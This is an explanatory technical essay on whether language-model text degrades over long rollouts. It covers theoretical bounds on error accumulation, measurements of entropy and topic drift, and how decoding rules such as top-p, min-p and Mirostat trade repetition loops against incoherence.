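Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make a correct text more likely. If a 1,000-token text has 90 decisive tokens with an error rate of 1% and 910 ordinary tokens with a rate of 0.01%, the chance that the whole text is correct is 37%, the same as with a uniform rate of 0.1%. The optimistic results also assume that k, the number of decisive tokens, grows more slowly than the text. The table shows the chance of a correct text if decisive tokens fail 1% of the time, the others never fail, and a 1,000-token text has 90 decisive tokens.

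| How the number of decisive tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 5.7% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The evidence for slow growth is weak. A fixed share of 9% would mean growth in proportion to length, as in the top row. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but this concerns how much of its input a model needs, and a long output could still contain many risky decisions. They also cite the success of majority voting over several answers to the same problem, but voting would work even if LeCun's formula were right, as long as wrong answers differed from one another more than right ones did. They describe their framework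 as a synthesis and haven't fitted it to data.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes the rate of decay depend on the kind of text. In code, most tokens depend on others close by, while in a poem a word may depend on rhymes and images throughout. Majumdar proves that in poem-like text, drift from earlier errors adds exponential decay of its own. The result for code only limits how bad the decay can be. It doesn't show that code does better, because under Majumdar's definitions no text can decay faster than exponentially. The proofs also assume that later tokens never undo an earlier error, except when an outside checker corrects the text.

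A base model should be judged on how well it simulates human text, not on whether its output is correct. Human documents contain false claims, bad arithmetic and abandoned plots, and longer documents contain more of them. A rollout that made the same kinds of errors as human writing, at the same rate, would have perfect simulation fidelity, even though its chance of being error-free would fall towards zero as it grew longer.

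### Low loss and bad text

Fidelity can fail too, even when a model predicts human text very well. Ryan Greenblatt (2023) gives a simple example in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*. He adds a token that never occurs in the training data to the vocabulary of a good language model. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step until it first appears, with the other probabilities scaled down to match. After that, the model writes only that token.

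On human text, where the new token never occurs, each real token now has 0.99 times its former probability. The log loss rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.2. But the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without the new one is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so 99.996% of 1,000-token rollouts contain it. It first appears after 100 tokens on average. The model could do anything after that token, not only repeat endlessly, without changing its loss on human text, because the token never occurs there.

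In Greenblatt's other example, every training document is like the web pages that print a hash before its phrase, with 30 tokens of hash followed by the 30 random tokens that it encodes. The model can't find a phrase to match the hash it has written, but checking is easy, so by token 60 it could detect that the two don't match. They always match in human documents, so a mismatch would be a reliable sign that the model is reading its own output. Its behaviour from then on would have no effect on its training loss.

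These examples show what kinds of models can have low loss, and nobody suggests that ordinary training is designed to produce them. Greenblatt also makes an exception for a model with perfect next-token probabilities, which is the case the simulator view relies on. Greenblatt claims that every real model falls short of this, and that small errors in prediction don't guarantee small errors in generation.

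The 1% example looks less paradoxical when one adds up the loss over a whole document. An extra 0.01 per token is an extra 10 over 1,000 tokens, and that is a lot. It means that the model gives a typical human document about 1/22,000 of the probability that it should. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, links this total to generation. If f is any score between 0 and 1 for a text, then

difference between the average f of human texts and of rollouts ≤ √(total excess loss / 2)

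An excess loss of 0.02 over the whole document guarantees a difference of at most 0.1, while an excess of 10 guarantees nothing. For a given level of fidelity, the tolerable excess loss per token is inversely proportional to the document's length.

### When length makes no difference

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that exposure bias is really a failure to generalise, and that it is a mistake to blame it all on training with human-written contexts. The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, each given the real text before it. Maximising the probability of real documents therefore requires real contexts, and a network with enough capacity can match the training distribution this way. Log loss scores a model only on the documents in the test set. It doesn't distinguish between a sensible new sentence and "I don't know" repeated three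 times if neither is in the test set and the model gives both the same probability.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) turned the positive half of this argument into a theorem in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The theorem uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two sources of text are. Its square is computed by taking the square root of each possible text's probability under both sources, squaring the difference between the two roots, and adding up the results for all texts. The squared distance is 0 if the sources give every text the same probability, and 2 if no text could come from both.

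Suppose people end half their letters with "Yours" and half with "Best", while a model writes "Yours" 90% of the time. The squared distance is 0.21, so the distance is 0.46. For any score between 0 and 1, the averages over the two sources differ by at most the distance. Here the shares of letters ending in "Yours" differ by 0.4, which is within the limit.

Suppose that training chooses, from N possible models, the one with the lowest log loss on n documents, and that one of the N is exactly right. Then, except with a small probability d,

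squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 × log(N / d) / n

With a million possible models, 10,000 documents and d = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so the distance is at most 0.061. If 1% of human documents contain a loop, then at most 7.1% of pure samples do. The formula doesn't depend on document length, so the same limit holds for texts of 100 tokens and of 100,000.

Small errors add up over a longer rollout, but a longer training document also provides more evidence against a model that is slightly wrong at every token. If documents are ten times longer, training on the same number of them can rule out errors ten times smaller per token, which offsets the accumulation over a rollout ten times longer. The older analysis doesn't capture this because it counts the steps at which learner and expert disagree, and Foster and colleagues show that this count doesn't become more accurate with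 longer documents.

The theorem requires that the same network serve every position, as it does in a language model, and that the score f have a fixed range for the whole text. With a separate model for each position, the bound regains a factor of length. If f counts bad tokens, its range grows with the text, and the number of documents needed can grow with the square of the length when the expert acts partly at random, as human authors in effect do.

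The main practical difficulty is the size of N, the number of possible networks. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power 112 billion, so the bound falls below 1 only with more than 155 billion training documents, or 155 trillion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. Networks usually generalise far better than this crude count implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the team's own tests, programs that learned to walk in a simulator or play an Atari game did equally well or slightly better over longer runs. A simplified test on language generation showed little effect of length, though the team calls those results more nuanced.

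### When no available model is right

The most important condition is that one of the possible models matches the true distribution exactly. A network of limited size probably can't represent the distribution of everything people write, and Greenblatt's hash documents are a case where it can't. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that without this condition, next-token training can choose a model that is much worse at generation than the best one available, and that the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

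An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that one human document in 10,000 is in a strange format. Model A is perfect on ordinary documents but has an excess loss of 2 per token on the strange ones, which averages to 0.0002 per token over all documents. Model B handles the strange format but gets the probabilities slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.0001 per token. Next-token training chooses B over A because B's average loss is lower.

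But A is the far better simulator. Its rollouts differ from human documents only in the rare strange cases, whatever their length, while B's errors accumulate as the text gets longer. If B's errors are spread evenly over the tokens, the best possible test could tell a human text from one of B's about 59% of the time at 1,000 tokens, 76% at 10,000 and 99% at 100,000. A incurs extra log loss on every token of its strange documents, so one bad document in 10,000 adds more to the loss than a slight fault in all of them.

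Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from human text, training with log loss can produce a model whose squared distance is of the order of ε² times the length, until that distance reaches its maximum. They also prove that the error can grow in proportion to length under any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. This includes methods in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts step by step, the standard remedy in imitation learning.

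Objectives that compare whole sequences aren't subject to this limit. The ρ-estimator, for example, keeps its error within a constant factor of the best available model's at any length. However, it requires solving a min-max optimisation problem, which is impractical at scale. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, even for a very simple family of language models with fixed features and learned weights.

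An experiment on financial data is consistent with this account. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) trained a model to predict streams of market messages, then ran it on its own output for 500 messages. The output's divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large over the last 25 messages as over the first 25, while the divergence between samples of real data stayed flat. More next-token training didn't slow the growth, but training against a critic that scored whole sequences reduced the accumulated excess divergence by 26%. The experiment doesn't prove that the model's limited capacity caused the growth, and results on market messages may not carry over to prose.

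Rohatgi and colleagues' results also describe the worst case. They show that next-token training loses a factor of length on some kinds of data, but they don't establish whether English is one of them.

### What the bounds leave open

Real models' loss is far from low enough to guarantee good rollouts. Xu and colleagues' repetition penalty lowered perplexity from 25.7 to 24.3, which is a fall of 0.056 in log loss per token, so their original Wikipedia model was at least that far from perfect. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess comes to at least 56, more than five times the excess in Greenblatt's 1% example. Even a much better model, with an excess of 0.001 per token, would reach a total of 1 at 1,000 tokens, where Pinsker's inequality allows a difference of up to 0.71 in any score.

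However, a large excess doesn't make bad rollouts inevitable. Model A's total excess at 100,000 tokens is 20, and nearly all its rollouts are perfect. The total depends on the probability the model assigns to human documents, and a model can assign far too little to a few kinds of document without writing anything strange itself. Two models with the same log loss can therefore produce rollouts of very different quality.

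The theorems of Foster and of Rohatgi also apply only to pure sampling. Greedy decoding and truncation sampling generate from a different distribution that training did not fit to human text, so the guarantee no longer applies, even if the model is perfect.

The bounds also do not predict what a failing text looks like. In Greenblatt's examples, anything can follow the telltale token. In practice, Wikipedia models that depart from human writing very often end up repeating a sentence, because of copying circuits and repetitive training data. Greenblatt similarly argues that the network's design and training method must determine any behaviour the training loss leaves unconstrained.

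Greenblatt predicted that even under pure sampling, real models' outputs longer than a few thousand tokens will often remain easy to tell from human text until the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs out of human control. Greenblatt wasn't confident of this, or even that the repetitive traps common in such samples reflect a real gap between prediction and generation.

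## Does generated text measurably get worse as it grows longer?

The theory allows a model's errors to accumulate quickly, slowly or not at all, so the question has to be settled by measurement. Two studies from 2019 seem to disagree. One found that models' text moved steadily away from human text over hundreds of tokens, while the other found that reading its own output barely harmed a model.

### Entropy climbs along a rollout

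In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Mark Braverman's team gave models snippets of human text and let them continue by pure sampling. They averaged the model's entropy at each position over more than 500 rollouts and used the value at token 700 to estimate the long-run value. The table gives the results as perplexities (e raised to the entropy). LSTMs are recurrent networks, and transformers are the attention-based design that nearly all current language models use.

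| Model | Training text | On human text | On its own text, at token 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 predicted human text best and had by far the largest rise. Its figure for human text is a little uncertain because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-2's training or validation data, so the team used New York Times articles instead.

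The team also published some rollouts from the Google Billion Words transformer. One begins as a press release for a company called Bluepoint Games. Within a paragraph, the company's name changes to BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive, then BlueMountain, and its location changes from Vancouver to Redwood City. This sample isn't typical, since the team chose openings that had led to unusually long output. But this model had the smallest rise in entropy in the table, so a modest rise can accompany text that has plainly lost coherence.

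GPT-2's average rose by 0.95 in natural logarithms, but this doesn't show how individual rollouts changed. Every rollout might have become somewhat less predictable, or a few might have collapsed completely. The average would have risen by the same amount if one rollout in eight had turned into uniformly random tokens while the others stayed exactly as predictable as human text.

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far entropy can stray. Let ε be the model's excess log loss per token, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. Then

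|log loss on human text − entropy on the model's own text| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) / T)

Strictly, this holds for a model with a tiny share of uniformly random text mixed in, so that no token has a probability close to zero. The first factor comes from Pinsker's inequality and grows with the square root of the product of error and length. The second factor is roughly the largest surprise one token can cause, about 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

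In practice the guarantee is very weak. At 700 tokens, an excess loss of only 0.00001 per token allows a gap of 1.3, more than GPT-2 showed. Above an excess loss of about 0.0007, the bound exceeds the highest possible entropy, so it no longer limits the gap. The Wikipedia model that Xu and colleagues trained had an excess loss at least 80 times that large.

The bound can't be made much tighter, because some models do perform this badly. The team's example, which resembles Greenblatt's, is a model that writes perfectly but has a small chance at each step of switching permanently to random words.

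In 2025, Cao and colleagues also measured a rise in newer base models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

### Swapping the model's text for human text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested exposure bias more directly. If reading its own output harms a model, giving it human text instead should help. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article it hadn't seen, followed by another 20 to 60 words written by either the model or a human. The model then wrote 20 more words by pure sampling, and the researchers scored those.

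One of their scores was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a collection of human text. They divided the score for what the model wrote after human text by the score for what it wrote after its own text, so a ratio above 1 means human text helped. For comparison, they repeated this with human text whose words they had shuffled.

| Words before the scored passage (after the opening) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
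|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text compared with the model's own | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Human text compared with shuffled human text | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 |

Four other scores, two of them for variety, also gave ratios between 0.999 and 1.008 for the model's own text. Lengths of 80 and 100 words made no difference. Shuffled text did worsen the scores, and replacing 30% of the human words with random ones worsened them by about 10%, so the test can detect damage. The scores worsened less when the model wrote more words between the shuffled passage and the scored one. He and colleagues call this self-recovery, and they suspect it keeps small errors from accumulating.

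Crowd workers mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the final 20 words 0.02 to 0.04 higher when they followed human text, and their consistency with the preceding text 0.11 to 0.13 higher. Neither gap clearly grew with length.

Here BLEU compares all the continuations with human writing in general, so it doesn't penalize a fluent passage for being about the wrong subject. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its context altogether would pass their test, since its output would be the same whatever the context was.

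A second experiment deals with most of this problem. The researchers used a large model in place of the human author and trained a smaller one on its writing. The large model's probabilities are then the correct ones after any context, including the small model's own text. The small model's next-word probabilities were between 0.1% and 2.7% further from the correct ones after its own text than after the large model's, depending on the distance measure and the length. After shuffled text, they were 87% to 89% further off.

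### How both results can be true

Braverman's team looked at token 700, while He and colleagues scored text only about 100 words into an article. If GPT-2's entropy rose at a steady rate, it would have gone only from 23.7 to 26.4 after 80 tokens, which would barely change a score that counts shared word sequences. The real curve may be steeper early on, though. The models also learned from different kinds of text. Wikipedia articles have a fairly fixed form, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages of every kind.

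I think the biggest difference is in what they measured, though.

He and colleagues asked whether the model predicts worse after its own text than after human text, while Braverman's team asked whether the resulting text is still like human text. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the model that copies the previous symbol of a string, with one slip in 1,000, is exactly as accurate after its own slips as after a perfect string. The ratio is therefore 1, but more than a quarter of the string comes out wrong.

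Together, the 2019 results suggest that errors add up even if each new one is no worse than the last. In somewhat longer texts, the errors themselves may also grow. Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% for GPT-2 under pure sampling, on texts of up to 512 tokens, well above the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues found, although their stand-in for a human author was less reliable.

### Tests at thousands of tokens

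Current models write far more than 700 tokens, and tests have grown longer too, but most of the long tests use instruction-tuned models. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made ten tuned models with 1 to 120 billion parameters write 16,000 tokens of fiction each by forbidding the token that ends a document. Another language model then rated 1,500-token stretches on a scale of 1 to 10.

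At temperature 1, the texts' ratings started at about 5 and fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. With five of the six truncation rules, 95% to 100% of texts fell into repetition that lasted to the end, compared with 41% under pure sampling. Penalizing repeated sequences cut the loop rate to between 27% and 38% but changed the ratings by at most 0.2 points, so loops weren't the whole problem.

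Forbidding the end token forces a model to keep writing after it has finished its story, and human documents offer little guidance on how to do that. In a gentler version of the test, the model could stop at any point and then received the instruction "Continue." The last stretch now scored between 3.8 and 4.5, and the loop rate under top-p sampling fell from 95% to 50%. A good part of the decline therefore came from forbidding the end token.

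A second language model largely agreed with the first about the averages, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the two judges could share a bias. The measured decline is based on comparing truncation rules with one another, without a human novel for comparison. Fifteen hundred tokens from the middle of a good novel may also look less coherent to a judge than its opening page.

Context length can also affect a model when it isn't reading its own output. Roush and colleagues had models continue human novels from points between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens in, and further for some models. The entropy of one Qwen model rose from 1.16 to 1.70 with depth, while that of Llama-3.1-8B fell. A rise in entropy late in a long rollout might therefore come from the length of the context rather than from the model reading its own text. Length is unlikely to explain the rise for base models up to 1,024 tokens,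 because log loss on human text stays flat over that range, but the same can't be assumed at 16,000 tokens.

In *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark that asks for texts of different lengths, a tuned model called Qwen-long scored 49.5 at the shortest length setting, 1k, and 29.8 at the longest, 8k. The drop is consistent with long texts decaying, but the longer assignments may simply be harder, and quality also fell when the input was long.

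There is also some evidence that text recovers on its own over longer stretches. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the tuned model gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text partway through. When the context held only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed the text out of its original group of similar texts and kept it out in about 36% of runs. When the context held the full history, this happened in about 50% of runs, and in 75% to 80% with 1,500 inserted tokens. Recovery was more common when the inserted text eventually dropped out of the context, which is also how deleting a loop from the cache stops it.

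### Measuring topic drift

Neither entropy nor BLEU is designed to catch topic drift. A simple measure compares the vocabulary at the two ends of a text:

topic drift = 1 − (content words that both thirds share / content words in either third)

Here drift compares the first and last thirds of the text, and content words are nouns, verbs and adjectives. The opening about Bridget and the ferry has nine of them: ferry, late, Bridget, sat, suitcase, counted, gulls, harbour and wall. Suppose the story ends, "The clerk slid the ticket across the counter and Bridget picked up her suitcase." That sentence has seven. The two passages share "Bridget" and "suitcase" out of 14 different words, so the drift is 0.86, although the story hasn't strayed. If the model had repeated one sentence about eleven gulls from start to finish, the drift would be 0.

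Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, used this measure of drift on 150-token continuations of 50 prompts from a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on web text. Greedy decoding scored 0.454 and top-p sampling 0.906. Naparstek attributes the lower greedy score to repetition rather than to keeping closer to the subject, and the other measurements support this. About 48% of the four-word sequences in the greedy text were repeats, compared with 0.6% under top-p. Adding a repetition penalty to greedy decoding removed the repeats and raised the drift to 0.966.

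Whether 0.906 is too high depends on how human writers score. Each third of a 150-token text has only about 50 tokens, and a human author wouldn't reuse many words between passages that short either. If human continuations of the same prompts averaged 0.90, top-p text would be nearly normal and greedy text would change far too little from one third to the next. If they averaged 0.75, top-p text would change too much and greedy text too little. The human texts must also be the same length, because longer passages tend to share more common words whatever they are about.

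Whether models or humans drift more can depend on the measure. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared year-to-year changes in human authors' writing with changes across matched series of model-written texts. Only 20% to 33% of the authors changed more than their machine counterparts in word choice, but 75% to 85% changed more in meaning, as measured by a network that turns passages into lists of numbers. These were series of separate texts, and a single long rollout may behave differently. Still, a drift study that uses only one of these measures could easily mislead.

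Studies also need a baseline for how often runs diverge by chance. Kaplanski found that two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time. If half of a study's rollouts end somewhere unexpected, most of that may be due to random sampling.

### Correlation dimension

Repetition lowers entropy and nonsense usually raises it, so a rollout that suffers from both can look normal on average. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, propose a measure of a text's overall structure, borrowed from the study of chaotic systems. A model reads the text and, at each position, produces a list of log probabilities for every possible next token. Two positions count as close if the distance between their lists is below a threshold r. Let S(r) be the share of all pairs of positions that are close. For small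 r,

S(r) is proportional to r^d

and d is the correlation dimension. If d is 2, doubling the threshold makes four times as many pairs close, and if d is 6.5, it makes about 90 times as many. In a loop, the model keeps returning to nearly the same predictions, so many pairs are already close at a tiny threshold and raising it adds few more. That gives a low d.

Articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* have a dimension of around 6.5 when measured with well-trained models. Explicitly repetitive text scores below 2, and text with shuffled words usually scores above 10. To test the measure on subtler faults, Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write deliberately bad answers to 20 general questions and compared them with normal answers.

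| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Perplexity falls for two of the faults and rises for the third, while the dimension falls for all three. The consistent direction is convenient, but the drop for incoherent answers is puzzling because shuffled text is also incoherent and its dimension is far above normal. GPT-4o's imitation of incoherence may not closely resemble a base model's decay into nonsense, and it isn't clear whether that decay would raise or lower the dimension.

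The normal range also depends heavily on the kind of text. With the same model, the estimated dimension was 5.04 for the normal answers and 6.56 for the encyclopedia articles, a larger gap than the one between normal and repetitive answers. A rollout that begins as an essay and turns into a plain question-and-answer page could therefore drop by about 1.5 in dimension without degenerating.

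## How do decoding choices trade loops against incoherence?

Most of the loops described so far came from greedy decoding, while the clearest rise in entropy came from pure sampling. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) produced both failures with a single model by changing only the decoding rule.

The team used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and is small by current standards. They prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training set and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each decoding rule. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. They also computed each passage's perplexity under GPT-2 Large, which measures how predictable the text was to the model that generated it.

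Beam search extends several partial texts at once (16 in the table) and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which the team introduced as nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

| Decoding rule | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
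|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Text from pure sampling almost never looped, but its perplexity was nearly twice that of human text, and it often made little sense. One passage contained an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. Each reduction in temperature or k made the text more predictable and increased looping.

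Top-p at 0.95 came close to human text in both perplexity and loop rate. The perplexity match is partly due to tuning, since the team tried many values of p and compared the results with the human figure. The loop rate is a more independent check. By that measure, 18 top-p passages looped, compared with 14 human passages.

### Why the most probable text isn't human

Even a good model's most probable text is bad, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ such sequences and only one of 100 heads, so 100 heads practically never comes up. Searching for the most probable text is like asking for the 100 heads, so the result is unlike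 human writing even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

Searching more thoroughly can make the text worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that, with a beam width of 64 or more, the most probable continuation was to stop immediately after the opening.

They also suggest a reason specific to language, which is that people avoid stating the obvious, so writers rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. They therefore argue that bigger models trained on next-word prediction are unlikely to solve the problem. That is right about greedy decoding and beam search, but it doesn't necessarily hold for pure sampling. If writers avoid the obvious, that affects how often each word comes next, so sampling from a model with the right probabilities would reproduce the habit.

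Meister and colleagues propose that people tend to choose words whose surprise (negative log probability) is close to the entropy at that point, so that each word carries about as much information as a reader would expect. In human text, they found that the gap between surprise and entropy clustered narrowly around zero. The evidence for their idea is the narrowness of the cluster, not its center. Entropy is by definition the average surprise, so any well-calibrated model would show an average gap of zero.

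### Cutting off the tail

Pure sampling avoids the 100-heads problem, but it can pick badly wrong tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them would be wrong. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but together they may come up often enough to matter. Holtzman and colleagues call them the unreliable tail. If sampling hits a badly wrong token once in 1,000 steps on average, 18% of 200-token passages and 86% of 2,000-token passages will contain at least one. The model then has to continue from that token.

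*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the tail as a kind of smoothing. Log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs, so training leaves a little probability on everything, including tokens no author would write. Truncation sets those tokens back to zero. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) attributes the problem to the output layer. GPT-2 Large computes its 50,000 scores from an internal state of only 1,280 numbers, so it can't set every score independently, and some wrong tokens get probability they shouldn't have. The paper proposes using the output layer's weights to work out which tokens could have a true probability of zero. This method can discard a fairly probable token and keep a less probable one, which no simple cutoff does.

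Simple cutoffs are what most people use. Besides top-k and top-p, a common one is min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

keep a token if P(token) ≥ base × P(most probable token)

They recommend a base of 0.05 to 0.1. In one of their examples, a story has reached "The battle that ensued". The table shows the model's probabilities for the next word before and after applying each of three truncation rules. Each rule discards some tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 100%.

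| Next word | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, base 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3% | 81.7% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| lasted | 9.5% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| between | 6.2% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 0 |
| left | 4.5% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| would | 3.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 6.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps three words, whatever their probabilities. Top-p adds words until their total probability passes 90%, which takes four. Min-p keeps the two words above 7.03%, a tenth of the top word's 70.3%. With a base of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would keep the same four words as top-p.

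The rules differ more when the model is nearly certain. In a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. Top-k still keeps a third word. Top-p and min-p keep only "light", although the other words have a combined probability of about 1 in 60. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* identifies this as a weakness of top-p, which cuts too many words when entropy is low. Cutting every alternative also locks the model into loops, as explained below.

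Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p for high temperatures. At temperature 3, the probability of "light" falls to 34.4% and many poor candidates become more likely. With top-p at 0.9, the model picks "light" only 38% of the time. With min-p, it picks "light" 81% of the time and "sunlight" otherwise, because the next candidate, "water", falls just below the cutoff.

### Controlling surprise

Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues derived from their account of human writing, can discard tokens for being too predictable. It ranks tokens by how close their surprise is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. After "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21, and the surprise is 0.82 for "all" and 1.11 for "the". "The" ranks first because its surprise is closer to the entropy, even though "all" is more probable. With a total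 of 0.2, a setting that Meister and colleagues used, the method always writes "the". With 0.9, it keeps "the", "all" and "your", as top-p would.

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the number of candidate tokens during generation to keep the average surprise near a target. The user sets this target, usually in bits (base-2 logarithms), and the program compares each token's surprise with it. The program allows fewer candidates at the next step if the token was too surprising and more if it was too predictable.

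Basu and colleagues wanted this feedback because the best cutoff depends on the length of the text. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue one passage for 900 tokens, ten times per setting. When k or p was low, surprise fell and repetition increased as the text went on, which they call the boredom trap. When k or p was high, surprise kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At some settings in between, surprise stayed level, as it did in the human continuation. The passage was about Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing. In 200-token samples from it, top-p at 0.4 repeated a sentence about a naval cipher until the limit, while pure sampling drifted from Shannon to a finding by Birmingham City Police.

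At 200 tokens, repetition depended almost entirely on average surprise, regardless of the sampler. Repeated sentences became rare above about 2.5 bits per token. The relation is partly built in, because self-reinforcement makes repeated text very predictable, but it does suggest that the samplers are mostly different ways of controlling average surprise. Mirostat can also repeat text when its target is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, it produced one sentence twice in a row with only small changes. Once a loop is strong, the most Mirostat can do is stop discarding candidate tokens, which amounts to pure sampling.

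### Quality, diversity and the dispute over min-p

People usually describe the choice of decoding rule as a tradeoff between the quality of each text and the diversity of texts generated from the same opening. Readers who rate one text at a time can judge only quality. Greedy decoding produces no diversity, and a tight sampling cutoff produces little.

At ordinary settings, human raters barely distinguish between the samplers. Meister and colleagues had people rate stories from a version of GPT-2 Large tuned on stories. Average ratings for nine combinations of sampler and setting ran from 4.09 to 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02, and human stories got 4.12. Typical sampling produced less repetitive text than top-k or top-p at 0.9, with repetition scores of about 0.30 against 0.35, but top-p at 0.95 also scored 0.30, and human stories scored 0.28.

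Nguyen and colleagues claimed more for min-p, on weak evidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B at temperature 3 scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the result probably shows only that min-p kept the output readable enough to contain an answer. At temperature 1, the model scored 25.9% with min-p and 25.0% with top-p. On school mathematics problems, top-p at temperature 0.7 had the best score in the comparison.

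Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the original study's data. That study had collected human ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of all its scores, but left them out. With these included, min-p beat a rival in only 1 of 12 comparisons after a correction for multiple tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran the school mathematics problems on nine models, in both base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with six cutoffs for each truncation rule. When every sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p performed about as well as the others. In a second human study by the original group, min-p led only at settings where every sampler scored worse than at other settings.

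So min-p makes very high temperatures usable, but there is little reason to use them. None of these tests involved long texts, where the decoding rule makes a big difference. In Roush and colleagues' 16,000-token stories, most truncation rules led to far more loops than pure sampling.

### Why truncation traps a model in a loop

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, explained this in October 2026. As long as a loop continues, the model's context is completely predictable, because it is the same text plus one more copy. The probability of each next token is therefore a fixed number that one can calculate in advance, and

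P(the loop survives m more copies) = product of the probabilities of all the tokens in those copies

Here the probabilities are the ones left after the decoding rule has done its work. If the rule turns all of them into 1, the loop never ends. Chen and Wang worked out when each rule does this to a token:

- Pure sampling never does, since every alternative keeps some probability.
- Greedy decoding does as soon as the repeating token is the most probable one.
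- Top-p does when the repeating token's probability reaches p (for any p above 0.5).
- Min-p does when every other token falls below the cutoff. With a base of 0.1, this can happen when the repeating token is only at 60%, if no other token reaches 6%.

Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.99. Under pure sampling, the model completes the next copy about 90% of the time. It completes twenty copies in a row, or 200 tokens, about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes all the alternatives because each loop token's probability exceeds the threshold, so the loop always continues until the length limit.

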